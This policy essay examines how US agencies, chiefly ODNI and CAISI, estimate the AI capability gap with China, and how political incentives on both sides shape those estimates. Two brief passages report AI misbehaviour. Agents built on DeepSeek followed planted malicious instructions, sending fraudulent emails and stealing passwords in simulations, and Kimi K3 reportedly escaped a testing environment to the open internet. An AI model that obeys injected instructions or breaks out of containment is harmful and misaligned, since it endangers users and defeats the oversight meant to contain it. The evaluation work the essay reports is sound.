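The 2024 China chapter and the 2026 passages on AI and China don't give a capability lag in months or a confidence level for any judgement about Chinese models. The 2026 passages don't mention DeepSeek or explain whether R1 changed anyone's mind. The language became stronger over the two years, but readers can't tell whether analysts learned something about Chinese models or only decided that AI deserved more space.

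In 2026 the agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, which would be true whether China was one month behind or three years. They were much more exact about other subjects. They expected the number of missiles threatening the United States to rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Later events could prove both of those statements wrong.

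ODNI has good reasons to be vague in a public document, and it offers officials more detail in classified briefings. The American government's most precise public estimate of the lag came from CAISI, a small testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI had published two sets of tests on Chinese models by the time the 2026 assessment appeared, and six weeks later it put the lag at about eight months. A classified estimate may exist, but outsiders cannot compare it with CAISI's.

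### Who has the job

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and expanded its duties, which are listed in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It was to lead assessments of American and adversary AI systems and of "the state of international AI competition", and to work on evaluation methods with the intelligence agencies. It was also to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI therefore had to both measure America's lead and promote American interests.

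The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added an instruction about Chinese models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes it as an order to research and publish evaluations of them, but the actual wording is narrower. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted it in a letter to Lutnick. It told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to publish nothing.

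In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, described the order in a letter to the White House on 26 June. He was worried by press reports that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

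Any such instruction did not take full effect at once. CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 after those reports, and its joint tests of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. But by August, according to Khanna, it had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, the one subject mentioned in the Action Plan's sentence.

| Body | Its task | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Annual threat assessment | General judgements about China's AI, without a lag |
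| CAISI | Tests of American and Chinese models | Scores and lags, until August 2026 |
| NSA, CISA and the Treasury | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nothing, unless officials release it |
| UK AISI | Tests of frontier models | Scores and lags, mainly for hacking |

ODNI also has an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which covers foreign technology more broadly. UK AISI is by far the best funded of the specialist testers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story.

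### What reformers asked for

After R1, critics of the intelligence agencies proposed several changes. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommended turning ODNI's technology office into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, with authority to plan collection, analyse secret and public sources together, and deal with companies. It also called for regular net assessments, which compare both sides' strengths instead of describing only the rival's. Analysts would draw on companies' knowledge and present the results to Congress and the public each year, alongside the threat assessment. A third proposal was to loosen the rules that made it hard for intelligence officers to consult American companies.

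In April 2025 the House Select Committee proposed measures to prevent strategic surprise. It called the government's existing approach piecemeal and wanted the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor China's progress towards AGI by identifying the most important laboratories, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks. It also proposed that the Pentagon include advanced AI in its war games and that security agencies prepare plans for possible crises.

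The government has most clearly adopted the proposal about the Commerce Department. Within two months of the committee's report, Lutnick had given CAISI the job of assessing adversary AI, much as Tim Fist had suggested. But CAISI has published only tests of existing models. Fist and the committee also wanted forecasts of future models, and no agency has published any.

There is less evidence that the other proposals were carried out. ODNI does not seem to have created the new centre. Its 2026 assessment covered AI and quantum computing in about two pages in total and did not compare American models with Chinese ones. Contact with companies may have improved more, because CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with American developers. These agreements show the government how capable frontier models are, which it needs to know to judge how far China is from the frontier. The White House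 also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By November 2026 Congress had turned to the use of Chinese models by American businesses. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that this use was already widespread and that much of it was hard to track. They recommended, among other measures, building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations were running, and punishing illicit copying.

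### Who gains from a large gap and who from a small one

On 30 September 2025, when CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He opened by crediting the president's Action Plan. In CAISI's tests, American models were far ahead in hacking but barely ahead in broad knowledge. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

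Lutnick's second claim, that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, had more support. NIST's summary reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. But a model can be easy to hijack and still be close to the frontier, so these results don't measure the size of the lead.

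Others used the same models to argue for very different policies:

| Date | Who | How they described China's position | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Critics of export controls, as described by Rush Doshi | DeepSeek had overcome or evaded the controls | Looser limits on chip sales |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee, quoting an unnamed American AI executive | About three months behind, not 18 | Tighter limits on chip sales |
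| May 2025 | Michael Kuiken, of a congressional commission on China | "Doing better than we think" | A public AGI programme costing $10–30 billion |
| September 2025 | Lutnick | "Far behind" | Less reliance on foreign AI |
| July 2026 | David Sacks | Kimi K3's first place in coding was "concerning" | Fewer rules for AI companies |
| July 2026 | Scott Bessent | Chinese models bore traces of American ones | Possible sanctions |
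| August 2026 | Khanna | Potentially three to six months behind | More testing and a permanent head for CAISI |

Estimates of a large American lead help officials who want credit for their policies and American companies that want customers to choose their models. Estimates of a small lead help almost anyone who wants the government to do something new, including people who want opposite things. Both sides of the argument over chip sales cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence, so the size of the lead cannot settle that argument by itself.

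Kuiken's position was the hardest to test. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should assume so "at all times". Someone who always assumes that China is hiding its best work will never accept a test showing that China is behind, although the case of Mythos showed that allowing for hidden models is sensible.

In their joint report of November 2026, the House committees credited Chinese models with "near-frontier performance" but attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. The first finding suggests a small gap between the two countries and the second a large one, but they are compatible because a copied skill works as well as an original one. Together they support both funding American open-weight models and punishing Chinese companies. The committees also warned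 that Chinese models might differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations would not detect. That may be true, but it means that even a reassuring test result need not change anyone's policy. Remler argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) that neither a ban on advanced Chinese models nor indifference to their risks would serve American interests.

Sacks favoured looser regulation and so had an interest in the estimate he gave in August 2025, but it was close to what Epoch AI found for open-weight models two months later. Such claims are easier to judge when the speaker names the models, the tests and the date. Sacks named no test. Lutnick had 19 benchmarks to cite, but his word "dominates" does not specify how large the lead was.

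The size of the lead matters most to people who want to slow AI development down. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow their companies only by as much as they lead China, according to Qian, who researches AI policy at the institute GovAI. On this view:

remaining lead = current lead − length of the slowdown

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was eight months, so a six-month slowdown would have reduced it to two. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, and the same slowdown would have eliminated a lead of that size. These calculations assume that a slowdown in America would not affect China. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too, and the lead would shrink by less.

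Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many still felt that China was winning, even though every benchmark comparison put it months behind, and they pointed to other advantages such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are limited more by advanced chips than by power. Qian argues that without an agreed target, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to regulation. Qian wants that objection to carry less weight, but the lack of a target does weaken the argument for delaying regulation.

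### The same numbers in China's official media

China's official media also selectively cite foreign estimates, as China Daily did with Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of a 3% gap. An American research service is a useful source for a state newspaper because foreign readers are more likely to believe it than a Chinese ministry.

A small gap between American and Chinese AI reflects well on Beijing's policies and suggests that American export controls have failed. It also helps Chinese companies sell their models abroad. But a large gap can be useful in China too. A researcher at a state-linked think tank, for example, cited Mythos to argue for self-reliance.

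American officials take credit when the gap between American and Chinese AI is large, while people who want more effort or money stress that it is small. In China the incentives are reversed, since a small gap is an achievement and a large one is a reason to work harder. Statements from the two countries are therefore likely to disagree even when both sides have read the same test results.

Journalists and scholars face less of this pressure, but their words can be just as vague. In September 2026 Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press, in an article carried by The Korea Times, that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The phrase is consistent with a lag of several months, during which new American models keep pushing Chinese ones such as K3 down the rankings.

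### Separating the testers from the advocates

The best defence of CAISI is that outsiders can check much of its work. It explains how it turns scores into an estimated lag, lists its benchmarks, and has tested models whose weights anyone can download. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, its private programming test. That description would let others judge whether the tasks were fair.

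CAISI's British partner, UK AISI, offers another check. It put its name to the hacking tests of K3, and has also published a different view from CAISI's on whether the gap is growing. The two institutes measured different things, but UK AISI would not have published a contrary view if it merely repeated Washington's preferred conclusion. Britain is an American ally, however, so officials in Beijing have no reason to consider it neutral.

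Members of both American parties have defended CAISI's public work. Budd praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones, and asked the White House to let it keep publishing as far as possible. Khanna asked why officials had blocked some of its reports and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

Control over the office is a bigger worry than the quality of its tests. In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Many people suspected hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. Two former officials said that the White House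 had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center had also stopped publishing its research.

The former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Critics of the arrangement feared that officials would change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president might bring more influence and money to the office, which had a budget of only $10 million.

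The arrangement could bias public estimates even if every test were conducted honestly. Suppose CAISI tested four Chinese models and found lags of four, five, seven and eight months behind American models, an average of six. If officials released only the two largest lags, the published average would be seven and a half months, and anyone who repeated those two tests would find nothing wrong with them.

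For this reason, a rule about publication would probably help more than moving CAISI to another department. If CAISI had to publish every completed evaluation by a fixed deadline, before any minister commented, officials could still call a result proof of dominance, but they could not choose which results people saw. A few findings, such as working methods of attack, would have to stay secret. CAISI should also lose its duty to promote American technology abroad, because foreign governments have little reason to trust measurements from an organisation that is supposed to help American companies win.

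Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force intended to keep the United States ahead in AI. If so, the official who oversees the threat assessment is also responsible for maintaining the lead it is supposed to assess.

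### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government seems to have said publicly that it will share test results, figures on computing power or anything else that would show how capable its models are. The channel is meant to stop an accident from becoming a crisis, which requires much less information than estimating capability does.

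Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. If an unreleased model did the same, the other government would learn from a full incident report that the model existed and could get past that kind of barrier. Each side therefore has a motive to report late or leave out details.

Arms control offers a precedent for sharing more. The New START treaty required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their nuclear forces, although ODNI notes that Russia has suspended those exchanges. Missiles are also easier to declare than AI capabilities because a government can count them, while even Anthropic was unsure how much Mythos could do. If both governments applied the same disclosure and audit rules to their companies, as the state-linked account Yuyuantantian demanded in August, and shared the results, the dialogue could provide evidence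 of capability. Until then, Washington will learn more about Chinese models by downloading them than through the dialogue.
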